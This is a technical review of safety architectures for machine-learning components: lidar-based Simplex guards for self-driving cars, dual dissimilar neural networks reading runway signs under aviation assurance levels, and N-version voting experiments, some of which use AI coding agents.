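The guarantee has three conditions:

- The obstacle must be at least as wide as the horizontal gap between beams.
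- It must lie beyond the point where the lowest beam meets the road, which is 6.7 m from the car with the lidar settings in Waymo's public dataset. Other sensors have to cover the area closer in.
- Each beam must return from the first obstacle it meets. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can all prevent this.

The car must be able to stop within the guaranteed distance, which limits its speed. The limit is calculated in the same way as for the rover approaching a wall. With braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 0.1 m, a car that must stop for the 0.75 m obstacle can travel at up to 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. If it must also stop for the 0.3 m box, the limit falls to 11.5 m/s. The limit therefore depends heavily on the size of the smallest obstacle the car must stop for, which the researchers assume a future safety standard will specify.

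Bad weather lowers the limit further. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues reduce the maximum speed to a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. For this car, that means about 6 m/s in haze and a brisk walking pace in dense fog. They leave measuring the lidar's current range to other researchers' methods.

### How the car finds a missed obstacle

In the 2022 design, the learned driver's commands pass through a safety layer made of conventional logic. The safety layer also receives the learned detector's list of objects.

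1. The safety layer runs the simple detector on the lidar data.
2. It compares the two results. If the simple detector has found an obstacle that the learned detector has not adequately detected, the safety layer registers a fault.
3. It calculates whether the car and the obstacle could occupy the same space within the time the car needs to stop.
4. If they could, it applies the emergency brake. Otherwise it passes the information to the learned driver and takes no other action.

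If the air becomes too thick for the lidar and the safety layer has found no critical fault in the learned detector, it can respond more mildly by signaling the learned driver to pull over.

This comparison concerns only whether an obstacle exists. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the learned detector misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. As soon as the learned detector detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. The researchers defend this by arguing that swerving or stopping might cause a worse collision with another vehicle, and that the safety layer can't determine which outcome is better. The design therefore protects the car from hitting a stationary obstacle that the learned detector has missed, but not from a bad decision about an obstacle that both detectors have found.

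### The 2022 simulations

The researchers tested the design in the LGSVL driving simulator, with Baidu's open-source Apollo 5.0 as the learned driver. Each run began with a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead and the car travelling at 5 to 40 m/s. Each configuration had 800 runs, with ten repetitions for each combination of eight speeds and ten distances. The researchers discarded some runs because the car left the road.

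In one configuration, the safety layer was set to treat the obstacle as missed. In another, Apollo was unavailable from the start, so the safety layer braked immediately, which is the best any emergency brake could do. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the two configurations behaved identically. Comparing them is a better test than counting collisions, because some runs began too close to the obstacle for any design to succeed. At 15 m/s, for example, a car needs 15 m to stop even with no delay, so it can't avoid a vehicle 10 m ahead by braking.

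Some runs above 17.71 m/s still ended in a safe stop, partly because the lidar sometimes detected the obstacle from farther away than the guarantee requires, and partly because false alarms made the car brake early. The scenario always had a vehicle in the way, so a false alarm could only help avoid a collision. The collision results are therefore a poor guide to how the car would behave on a clear road.

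The simple detector took 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for Apollo's segmentation of the scene. At worst, the simple detector took 38 milliseconds and the fault check took another 10. This total delay of 48 milliseconds is longer than the 10 milliseconds used in the speed calculation, but it lowers the maximum speed only from 17.7 to 17.4 m/s.

Both layers ran on one computer, which was therefore a single point of failure, and Bansal and colleagues left their isolation for later work.

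### From needless stops to an exchange of information

Perception Simplex supervises the learned driver in one direction only. Its safety layer can override the driver, but only by bringing the car to a full stop. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) report in *Synergistic Simplex* that this can seriously hamper a car even when the learned part is working properly. The safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

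Their 2026 design adds a link in each direction between the safety layer and the learned driver. If the driver proposes an unsafe action, then before overriding it, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the action violates, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new plan. It checks the new plan too, and brakes if that is also unsafe.

The car carries out the original action, the revised action or the safety layer's own safe action. The first two must pass the check, and the third is safe by assumption. The safety proof therefore depends on the check being correct and on a safe action always being available, which means the car must stay in the recoverable region. But the published algorithm sets no deadline for the new plan. At 17.7 m/s, waiting a tenth of a second uses up 1.8 m of braking distance, so a real car's speed limit would need to account for the wait.

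The link in the other direction is more controversial, because it brings learned information into the safety layer. According to the researchers, certification standards prohibit this when nobody can verify the information. They propose a rule for exceptions, based on a diagram of which functions depend on which:

| Source of the learned information | Example | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| A function that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it | Lane detection | Yes |
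| A function that feeds the learned obstacle detector | Preparation of the sensor data | No, because one error could corrupt both detectors |
| A function that depends on the learned obstacle detector | Path planning | No, because it would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover |

The safety layer uses the lane boundaries to choose its response. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles elsewhere. If only the learned obstacle detector fails, the lane boundaries are still correct, so the safety layer brakes when it should and the new design has the same guarantee as Perception Simplex.

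If lane detection fails as well, neither design guarantees safety, but the new one is more vulnerable. A wrong lane boundary can make a stopped lorry appear to be in the next lane, so the safety layer releases the throttle when it should brake. Perception Simplex doesn't use the boundary, so it would brake.

The researchers' formulas show how much this can matter. Suppose that both learned functions have failed. Let a be the probability that the lane error alone leads to unsafe driving, b the same probability for the missed obstacle without a guard, and c the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The chance of unsafe driving is then

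- a + b − ab for the learned driver alone,
- a for Perception Simplex,
- a + bc − abc for Synergistic Simplex.

With invented values of 0.2 for a, 0.9 for b and 0.5 for c, the results are 0.92, 0.20 and 0.56. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but it is marginal only if c is small or the two failures seldom coincide.

Errors in the lane boundaries and the obstacle list may well coincide. In the tested system, one trained model produces both from the same camera and lidar. Neither output feeds the other, so the pair satisfies the rule, which keeps errors from passing directly from one function to the other. But glare on a wet road could still spoil both outputs, because the rule does not address common causes.

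The researchers compare their reliance on lane detection to the usual assumption that the brakes work. They add that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. But engineers can estimate how often brakes fail, which they can't yet do for a learned lane detector. And a drifting car still benefits from a guard that brakes for the lorry.

### The 2026 simulations

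The main tests used the CARLA simulator and the learned driver TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. They tested only the link that carries lane information, because TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints.

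| System | Missed obstacle in the car's lane | Missed obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | Collided in every run | Finished every run, in 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Finished 1 run in 10, in 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | Stopped safely in every run | Finished 7 runs in 10, in 15.1 seconds |

When the obstacle was in the next lane, every stop was needless. Lane information cut these stops from nine to three, and the remaining three occurred when the obstacle appeared to encroach slightly on the car's lane. Even the successful runs took over 40 per cent longer than with the learned driver alone, which drove faster than the guaranteed safe speed. The drop in needless stops is large for such a small test, but every run assumed correct lane detection, so the test did not measure the added risk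 of relying on it.

The lidar took only two measurements a second. If half a second can pass before the safety layer receives a new scan, the maximum speed under the 2022 formula falls from 17.7 to 14.4 m/s, with the other values unchanged.

For the other link, the researchers used nuPlan, a simulator whose planner does accept constraints. In 39 runs with a missed obstacle in the car's lane, the car finished 29, because the planner sometimes had it change lanes before it reached the braking zone. The 2026 paper doesn't test the two links together.

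The proofs for all three designs assume that obstacles are either standing still or moving away from the car, and that the sensors work. As on the rover, the lidar is a single point of failure for the guarantee. The learned detector in the 2026 tests also used a camera, but the camera helps only if the detector can work without the lidar.

### Trusting learned components as little as possible

The three designs fit a more general position in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of a critical component before they can rely on it, and that nobody can have this for a large neural network. They therefore recommend minimising trust in learned components and surrounding them with simpler guards. They also see merit in trying to make the learned components themselves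 trustworthy, but they start from the guards. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object to a shift in emphasis from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a guard is most useful when checking a result is easier than producing it. Checking a planned path is easier than planning it if the positions of all the obstacles are known. Finding those positions is harder, and on a busy road it usually takes machine learning. The guard then needs a learned component of its own, and the argument for having a guard no longer seems to hold.

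Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) offer several answers in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. The simplest is to keep the guard's task so narrow that it doesn't need learned perception. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, can work with radar and a few equations of motion. Engineers can give strong assurance for it under very limited conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. The system may still brake needlessly or harshly, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

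Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a third system between the learned driver and the emergency brake. It would also use machine learning, but it would build a simpler picture of the road and act earlier and more gently than the brake. Because the brake would still keep the car safe, engineers would have to show only that the third system reduces how often the brake has to act, which is much easier than proving that it ensures safety. The benefit depends on the third system not making the same mistakes as the learned driver. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it reasonable to expect some independence between the two, but warn against assuming it and note that it is hard to measure.

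Another option is to build several emergency systems, each for one kind of road, and let a learned selector activate the right one. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the kind of road may be simple enough that a learned component could be adequately trusted to do it. But a selector that mistakes a city street for a highway could turn off the protection the car needs, so the selector itself could become a single point of failure.

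In the longer term, they would prefer a perception system that engineers can assure directly. It would model its surroundings, predict the next sensor readings, and examine the scene more carefully when the actual readings differ greatly from the prediction. They present this as a research goal and offer no test results.

### A plastic bag and a child at the kerb

Suppose a plastic bag 0.3 m high lies in the road. Geometry gives its size and position but not its weight. In the 2022 design, if the learned detector lists the bag and the planner decides to drive over it, the two detectors' results match and the safety layer does nothing. If the learned detector leaves the bag out because it is harmless, the safety layer treats it as a missed obstacle and brakes hard.

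The danger arises when the learned detector labels a concrete block as a bag. Both detectors have found an obstacle, so the safety layer allows the car to drive into it. A stricter guard could check the planned path instead of the list of objects, as the general algorithm from 2026 does. That guard would stop the car for the block, but also for every bag the car couldn't steer around.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case with a cardboard box. The learned driver would run over it, and the emergency system would brake at the last moment. A middle system could classify the box as a possible hazard much earlier and have the car change lanes "just in case". If the next lane is free, this avoids both the impact and the hard stop without the need to identify the object.

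A child standing at the kerb presents the opposite problem, because nothing is in the road yet. The 2026 design would probably place the child in the zone that the safety layer ignores. Perception Simplex might stop for the child, but it might also stop for a lamp post, since geometry can't show which one is about to move.

If the child steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), the simple detector can trigger the brakes but can't prevent the collision. With the braking rate and the 48-millisecond delay from the 2022 tests, the car hits the child at about 6.3 m/s. The car's initial speed is well below the "safe" maximum of 17.7 m/s, but that maximum applies to stationary obstacles.

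The learned component can prevent a collision on this street by recognising a child and slowing the car to 10 m/s beforehand, so that the car can stop in about 7.2 m. If it misses the child, the emergency brake can't prevent the collision, but still cuts the impact speed by more than half. The learned component is therefore worth having even if it isn't trustworthy.

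## Runway signs: two dissimilar neural networks

A geometric check can detect a solid object beside a taxiway, but it cannot read what is written on it. Pilots taxiing to a runway have to read signs, and missing the one that marks the holding position can put their aircraft in the path of one that is landing. Software that reads signs from camera images will almost certainly use machine learning, and no simple rule can check whether it read the letters correctly. One remedy is to train a second network and compare the two networks' outputs. How much that helps with certification depends on how aviation assigns assurance levels.

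### How a function gets its level

Safety engineers list the ways a function can fail, classify each by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and use the result to assign the function a level from A to E. A function gets level A if its failure could be catastrophic, D if its failure has only minor effects, and E if its failure doesn't affect safety.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives that developers must meet for each level, such as tracing every detailed requirement to a higher one or showing that the tests have run every statement in the code. A function also has a target failure rate per hour of operation. Fenn and colleagues treat the level and the failure rate separately because levels address design mistakes, not parts that wear out.

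Architecture can change which part needs which level. If the whole function needs level A, Fenn and colleagues discuss these allocations:

| Arrangement | Conventional part | Learned part | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned component with a monitor | Monitor at A | C | Against wrong output |
| Learned primary with a backup | Backup at A | C | Against loss of the function |
| Both combined | Monitor and backup at A | C | Against both |

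ARP4754A, the industry guideline on aircraft systems, allows a primary at level A and a backup at level C if the two are independent enough. The second row reverses this allocation because its primary is learned, and engineers know how to build the backup's conventional logic to level A.

The reduction to C requires that the monitor correctly detect every failure of the learned component under all operating conditions, and that no such failure can disable the monitor. Isolation may meet the second requirement, but Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet the first for a neural network.

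Designers can also take credit for architecture only once when lowering a component's level. Suppose a team lowers a sign reader from level A to level C because a separate conventional system guards against the same hazard. A second team then splits the sign reader into two networks and lowers each to level D. The second reduction isn't allowed, although each team may think it has followed the rules.

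In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, argue that a monitor should not lower the assurance level of the network it guards. A monitor able to recognise every unsafe condition may become as complex as the network, in which case it would be better to work on the network itself. Even a perfect monitor only detects that the network has failed and does not show that it does its job. They also question the safe response, since a taxiing aircraft can brake to a standstill, but standing still on an active runway may be dangerous.

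The report proposes assigning a high level to the network, its tracking software and its detector for unfamiliar inputs as a group. It leaves open whether later work could justify some credit for a monitor. The report comes from a 2020–2021 project and isn't binding.

### One sign reader, three levels

The Runway Sign Classifier is a research system from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center. It finds airport signs in the images from a forward-facing camera and reads them. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe three versions, and the level depends on what the aircraft does with the answer:

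- The first version shows the signs to the pilots, who still look out of the window and control the aircraft. Its failure has minor effects, so it gets level D.
- The second warns the crew or brakes automatically in dangerous situations, such as crossing a holding position without the controller's approval. It gets level C.
- The third feeds software that taxis the aircraft by itself. It would need B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

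The team had already built the first version with a single network and argued that it met the objectives for level D. The 2023 work addresses the second version, which targets level C. That level adds 23 objectives from DO-178C and its companion for model-based development, and some of them make little sense for a neural network. For example, nobody can trace one of its millions of weights to a requirement, and running every line of its code proves almost nothing, because the same few lines run for every image.

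The team therefore added a second network and a monitor that compares the two. Each network needs to meet only level D, while the team claims level C for the whole system. Unlike the allocations above, where a conventional part must meet the stricter level, this design uses learned parts for both sign readers, so the claim to level C depends on the two networks being unlikely to make the same mistake.

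### What differs between the two networks

The requirements call for differences of several kinds:

| Difference | First network | Second network | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage, built on a 19-layer network | Faster R-CNN, which proposes likely regions and then classifies them, built on a 50-layer network | Done |
| Training and test images | From the FlightGear flight simulator | From the X-Plane flight simulator | Done |
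| Language and tools | MATLAB | Python and PyTorch | Done |
| Developers | One set of people | Different people | Done |
| Electronic hardware | One type | A different type | Required, not tested |

Another requirement is that different people or groups verify the two networks. The team also kept the two sets of images in separate repositories so that no images could leak from one set to the other.

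Each difference guards against a different common cause of failure. A bug in MATLAB's vision software can't affect a network built with PyTorch. Two developers working on separate networks are less likely to misread a requirement in the same way than one developer working on both. Separate training images matter most for a learned component, because a gap in the training data leaves a gap in what the network learns.

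However, both sets of images must meet the same list of data requirements. The list covers three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather, and four times of day (dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk), but not night. The camera must be 10 to 16 metres from the sign. If the list omits something that occurs in service, both networks may be trained without it, however carefully the developers keep the images apart. The specification in the Ariane accident similarly omitted the relevant trajectory.

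Both networks also learned from simulated scenes. Two simulators will draw fog or worn paint differently, but both may draw it more neatly than it appears through a wet camera lens in Boston. Cima and colleagues' network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, probably because it had trained on a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mast. A second network trained on different pictures of the same helicopter could easily have learned to make the same mistake.

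The two networks may also share a starting point. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén observe in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* that developers usually fine-tune a network that somebody has already trained. Dmitriev and colleagues don't say whether they did this. If both networks began with weights learned from the same public collection of photographs, the simulators would have supplied the data for only the last part of their training.

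### What happens when they disagree

Each network returns a sign's type and a box around the sign in the image. The monitor accepts a reading only if both networks return the same type and their boxes overlap enough. It measures overlap by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio known as intersection over union. The ratio ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

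The threshold is 0.32, which is lenient. Suppose both networks draw boxes of the same size, each 100 pixels wide, but one box sits 50 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 50 pixels of width and together cover 150, so the score is 50 ÷ 150 = 0.33, and the reading passes.

If both conditions hold, the monitor forwards the first network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. As in any duplex arrangement, a disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, so the crew then has to read the sign unaided.

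If the crew has come to rely on a system to warn them of a holding position, a missing warning is a hazard. When the two networks disagree, the flag at least lets the cockpit display show that the reader isn't working. It is worse if both networks miss the sign, because there are then no boxes to compare and no disagreement to report, so the pilots get neither a warning nor any indication that one is missing. Comparing the networks protects mainly against false readings, but a missed sign can also lead to the accident this version is meant to prevent.

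The team chose an overlap threshold of 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95 per cent of the time. On the FlightGear test images, the average overlap was 0.66. The published standard deviation of 0.54 must be a misprint, since values between 0 and 1 can't vary that much. The curve the team fitted to the results implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 and puts just under 2 per cent of the overlaps below the threshold. That figure doesn't include disagreements about the type of sign.

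The threshold thus follows from how often the system should give an answer. A designer starting from the hazard would instead limit how often a wrong answer may pass, then look for a threshold that meets that limit.

### What the tests measured

Dmitriev and colleagues report an average detection precision of 100 per cent for the second network on its test images. Precision is the share of reported signs that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many signs the network missed. A network that reported only half the signs would still have perfect precision if every report was correct.

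The other measurement is the distribution of overlaps between the two networks' boxes, which the team considers consistent with the dissimilarity it built in. But overlap measures how closely the boxes match, not whether the networks are correct. Two networks that both misread a weathered "B" as an "8" would draw nearly the same box around it and score close to 1. An average of 0.66 also doesn't show that the networks err on different images, because two correct networks can draw slightly different boxes.

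The study doesn't report how many images led both networks to make the same mistake, which is the count needed to test their independence. The claim to independence therefore rests on the differences in design, data, tools and people. Those differences are good reasons to expect fewer shared errors, but they don't show how many remain. Doran and Reif's pair of digit readers also differed in design, yet they shared many errors.

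The team could have counted the shared errors fairly easily, because it had already run both networks on the FlightGear images to measure the overlaps. Showing that their rate is low enough takes more work. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that shared errors occur on fewer than one image in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 independent images with no shared errors. Successive frames of the same sign are hardly independent, and simulated images establish the rate only for the simulator.

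This gap affects the certification argument. Of the 23 extra objectives, the team reports meeting 14 directly. It covered four about testing the final code by testing the networks themselves, before installing them on aircraft hardware. It used the architecture to justify the other five. These include tracing the network's behaviour to requirements and showing that the tests cover it, which are the standard's main defences against unintended behaviour. If the networks share more errors than expected, the architecture is a weak substitute for those defences.

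The system also has only one camera, one image-preparation stage and one monitor. Dmitriev and colleagues leave the camera and the image preparation out of the study because developers can certify them by conventional methods. Certification can show that the camera works as designed, but a smear on its lens would still affect the images that both networks receive.

A system can depend less on two learned sign readers by checking their outputs against something that isn't learned. Forsberg and colleagues sketch a landing aid that detects lights, surfaces and markings with diverse sensors, then compares them with a stored record of what the airport contains. A sign reader could likewise reject a "B" where the airport map has only an "A". If the aircraft's position and the map are correct, the map could also reveal a sign that both networks missed, which comparing their outputs can't do.

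### Three cameras and a runway

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, published in July 2026, Paul, Prince and colleagues, from GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, examine a hypothetical system at the strictest assurance level (DAL A) that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work, but the report doesn't represent FAA policy.

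The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds its own perception unit, which has a neural network and a filter that rejects unfamiliar images. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. The flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates and sends a correction to the autopilot.

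The safety assessment found failure conditions at three depths:

| Where | Failure condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No lateral steering | Catastrophic |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | Catastrophic |
| The three perception units together | No correction data from any unit | Catastrophic |
| The three perception units together | Dangerously misleading correction | Catastrophic |
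| A network | Distortion or noise that was absent from the training images | Wrong correction |
| A network | Input unlike the training images, which the filter rejects | No correction |

Paul and colleagues describe the list as representative, not exhaustive. They note that a wrong answer to a new but ordinary image is expected behavior for such networks, but they still class it as a failure condition if it can lead to harm further up the system.

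The last two rows show a problem with the filter. It replaces a possibly wrong value with no value, but here losing the function is as serious as getting it wrong. If snow covers the centre line and all three filters reject the view, the aircraft has no lateral guidance just after touchdown.

To catch wrong values, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The requirement doesn't cover two units that agree on a wrong answer, or specify how long a cycle lasts. An aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second with its nose 3 degrees off line would drift about 3 metres sideways before the announcement at ten cycles a second, but 31 metres at one cycle a second, which would take it off most runways.

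The announcement helps only if somebody can respond. The study covers one scenario in which a human can override the autopilot and another with no human. It doesn't describe a fallback for steering in the second scenario after all three units disagree.

It also does not name any difference between the three networks. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a "simple notional example", so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished design, but the network they studied shows why the omission matters. Its training images all came from one runway, taken by a simulated camera on the right wing of a small aircraft. Software shrinks each image to 8 by 16 pixels before it reaches the network. In tests on about 26,000 images, the mean squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies, but 15.7 at night.

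Three copies of this network would all get worse at dusk for the same reason. Separate cameras protect against a dirty lens or a broken cable, but not against fading light. The study did not measure three units working together, so it offers no evidence on how often they would agree on a wrong position.

The assessment keeps the perception function at level A, and Paul and colleagues don't use the three units to argue for a lower level. They focus mainly on a different way of making the safety case, in which developers must show that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the product implements it correctly, and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these "overarching properties" as an alternative for software that existing standards don't suit. For the third property, Paul and colleagues concluded that requirements on the network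 alone would not be enough. The equipment that receives its output also has to catch some of its errors, so the comparison in the flight management system is part of the safety argument for each network.

### What the rules allow in 2026

Neither Europe nor the United States appears to have adopted a rule on how much credit two dissimilar learned components deserve. A developer can use the general guideline for aircraft systems, which allows lower assurance levels for sufficiently independent parts, but Fenn and colleagues found no guidance on what evidence would justify such an architecture when it contains machine learning. The guideline has since been revised as ARP4754B. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) explains parts of the revision but contains only recommendations.

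EASA is furthest along with rules specific to AI. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, tie the work to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal appeared in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2 on a scale of autonomy unrelated to the assurance levels A to E. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency allowed three months for comments and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework in the rules for each field of aviation.

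That scope covers a sign reader that informs pilots, but it leaves out the hardest cases, including a version that would taxi an aircraft by itself and the runway alignment system when no human supervises it.

Industry has been writing its own standard since 2019, through a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers the development of aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*), when the two organizations aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

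Even a finished standard may not settle the matter. Fenn and colleagues, two of whom sat on the committee, wrote in 2023 that the draft's guidance on architecture was largely implicit. Cima and colleagues compare a group of differently trained networks to the dissimilar versions of conventional software, but mainly as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, on which the networks are likely to disagree.

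An authority would also need a way to measure how different two networks are. Forsberg and colleagues think mathematical measures of diversity may be possible but leave them to future work. Without such a measure, a reviewer can confirm that two teams used different languages and simulators, but can't tell how often both networks will misread the same sign.

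## Voting experiments: do differently built versions fail independently?

Nobody has counted how often the two runway sign readers misread the same sign. Doing so requires running both versions on the same inputs and recording when both fail. Researchers did this in the 1980s for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a computer votes on the results. Researchers have since done the same with AI-written programs and neural networks.

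### What a vote is worth if failures are independent

Suppose three versions each fail on a fraction p of inputs, independently of one another, and the voter itself never fails. A two-out-of-three vote fails when exactly two versions fail, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

If p is 1 in 1,000, the vote fails about 3 times in a million. Cutting each version's failure rate by a factor of ten cuts the vote's failure rate by a factor of about a hundred.

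The formula slightly overestimates the chance of failure if versions can be wrong in many ways, because two different wrong answers can't outvote the third version. But for a yes-or-no output such as "brake", two wrong answers are always the same.

To see what happens without independence, take two versions that fail on input x with probabilities a(x) and b(x). Averaged over the inputs X that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

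E[a(X)b(X)] = E[a(X)] × E[b(X)] + Cov(a(X), b(X)).

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the product of their average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. If three versions have the same failure rate p and each pair has covariance c, the majority vote fails with probability 3(p² + c) − 2t, where t is the probability that all three fail together.

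Even a small covariance can be much larger than the p² term. If p is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 in 100,000, each pair of versions fails together on 11 inputs in a million. The vote then fails on 11 to 33 inputs in a million, depending on how often all three versions fail together (t), instead of the 3 expected if they failed independently.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, measures this by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means the channels fail together more often than independent ones would. Ghanem proposed the ratio for AI models that write code and the models that check that code, but it applies to any two channels. For Doran and Reif's pair of digit readers, it is at least 28.

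### Why some inputs defeat every version

In 1985 David Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why keeping teams apart doesn't make their failures independent. Imagine all the versions that competent teams might write from one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two versions picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the rate of joint failure is

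E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ(X)),

where p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, versions from separate teams will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never exchange a word.

On any single input, a two-out-of-three vote fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. That is less than θ when θ is below one half and more than θ when it is above. Voting therefore helps on inputs that most versions get right, and does harm on inputs that most get wrong. In these invented cases, a single version always fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs overall:

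| Which inputs cause the failures | Chance that a version fails on them | Overall failure rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All of them equally | 0.5% | 0.0075% |
| The hardest 5% | 10% | 0.14% |
| The hardest 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| The hardest 0.625% | 80% | 0.56% |

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own hard inputs, so the covariance between the methods' failure probabilities can be negative. Suppose a camera fails only in low sun, on half of those inputs, and a radar fails only near steel bridges, also on half of those inputs. If each condition affects 1 per cent of all inputs and the two never occur together, each sensor fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs, but they never fail together. Independence would predict 25 joint failures in a million inputs. This is the strongest argument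 for pairing a learned detector with a simple geometric one.

Engineers who calculate hardware reliability often use a cruder model. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that come from a common cause and disable every channel at once. A two-out-of-three vote then fails with a probability of about

3((1 − β)p)² + βp.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10 per cent, the independent part contributes 2.4 failures in a million and the common part contributes 100. Halving p therefore roughly halves the total, whereas it would quarter the total if failures were independent. Once the channels are fairly reliable, reducing what they share helps more than improving each one.

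Hardware engineers typically estimate β from experience with similar equipment and from how well a design separates its channels. For learned components, the only safe course is to measure how much their errors overlap. In Doran and Reif's test, the other network gave the same wrong digit for 45 per cent of the better network's errors.

### Twenty-seven programmers and a missile interceptor

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe that experiment and repeat it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. In the original experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote the same program in Pascal, without communicating. The program took a set of radar points and determined whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random inputs.

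The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same researchers and Susan Brilliant later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, particularly in geometry.

This result refuted the assumption of independence, but voting can still be useful. As Les Hatton argued in 1997, a vote can fail far more often than 3p², the rate expected under independence, and still fail less often than a single program.

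### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five AI coding tools, which ran 23 language models between them. Each model made one attempt in each of Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in all. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200-case screening. The other 48 were then tested on the million inputs.

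These 48 versions are conventional code written by AI, and no neural network runs when one of them determines whether to launch. The experiment shows how alike AI-written programs are, but it gives no direct evidence about neural networks that vote while a machine is operating.

Twenty-seven of the versions never failed. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicted 115. The published totals fit the following pattern exactly:

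- Eighteen versions fail on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of them fail on nothing else.
- Two other versions share a separate set of 10 inputs.
- The worst version fails on 10,469 inputs, and no other version fails on any of them.

The most common mistake was again in geometry. Two of the program's 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which has a radius of 13, and so wrongly concluded that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several of the tools, since a misconception about circles doesn't depend on the programming language.

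Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. They found one ambiguity in it, about how to compare angles almost equal to a threshold. But the circle mistake looks like a plain error that a clearer specification might not have prevented.

### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible sets of three versions. On average, a single version failed on 387.44 inputs, and a vote among three failed on 130.99.

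If the versions had failed independently, the expected average would have been at most 3 × 0.00038744², or about 0.45 failures per million inputs. The observed average was about 290 times higher, though voting still cut failures to a third.

The worst version accounts for 85 per cent of that improvement. It alone adds 10,469 ÷ 48 ≈ 218 to the single-version average, and voting removes all its failures because no other version shares them.

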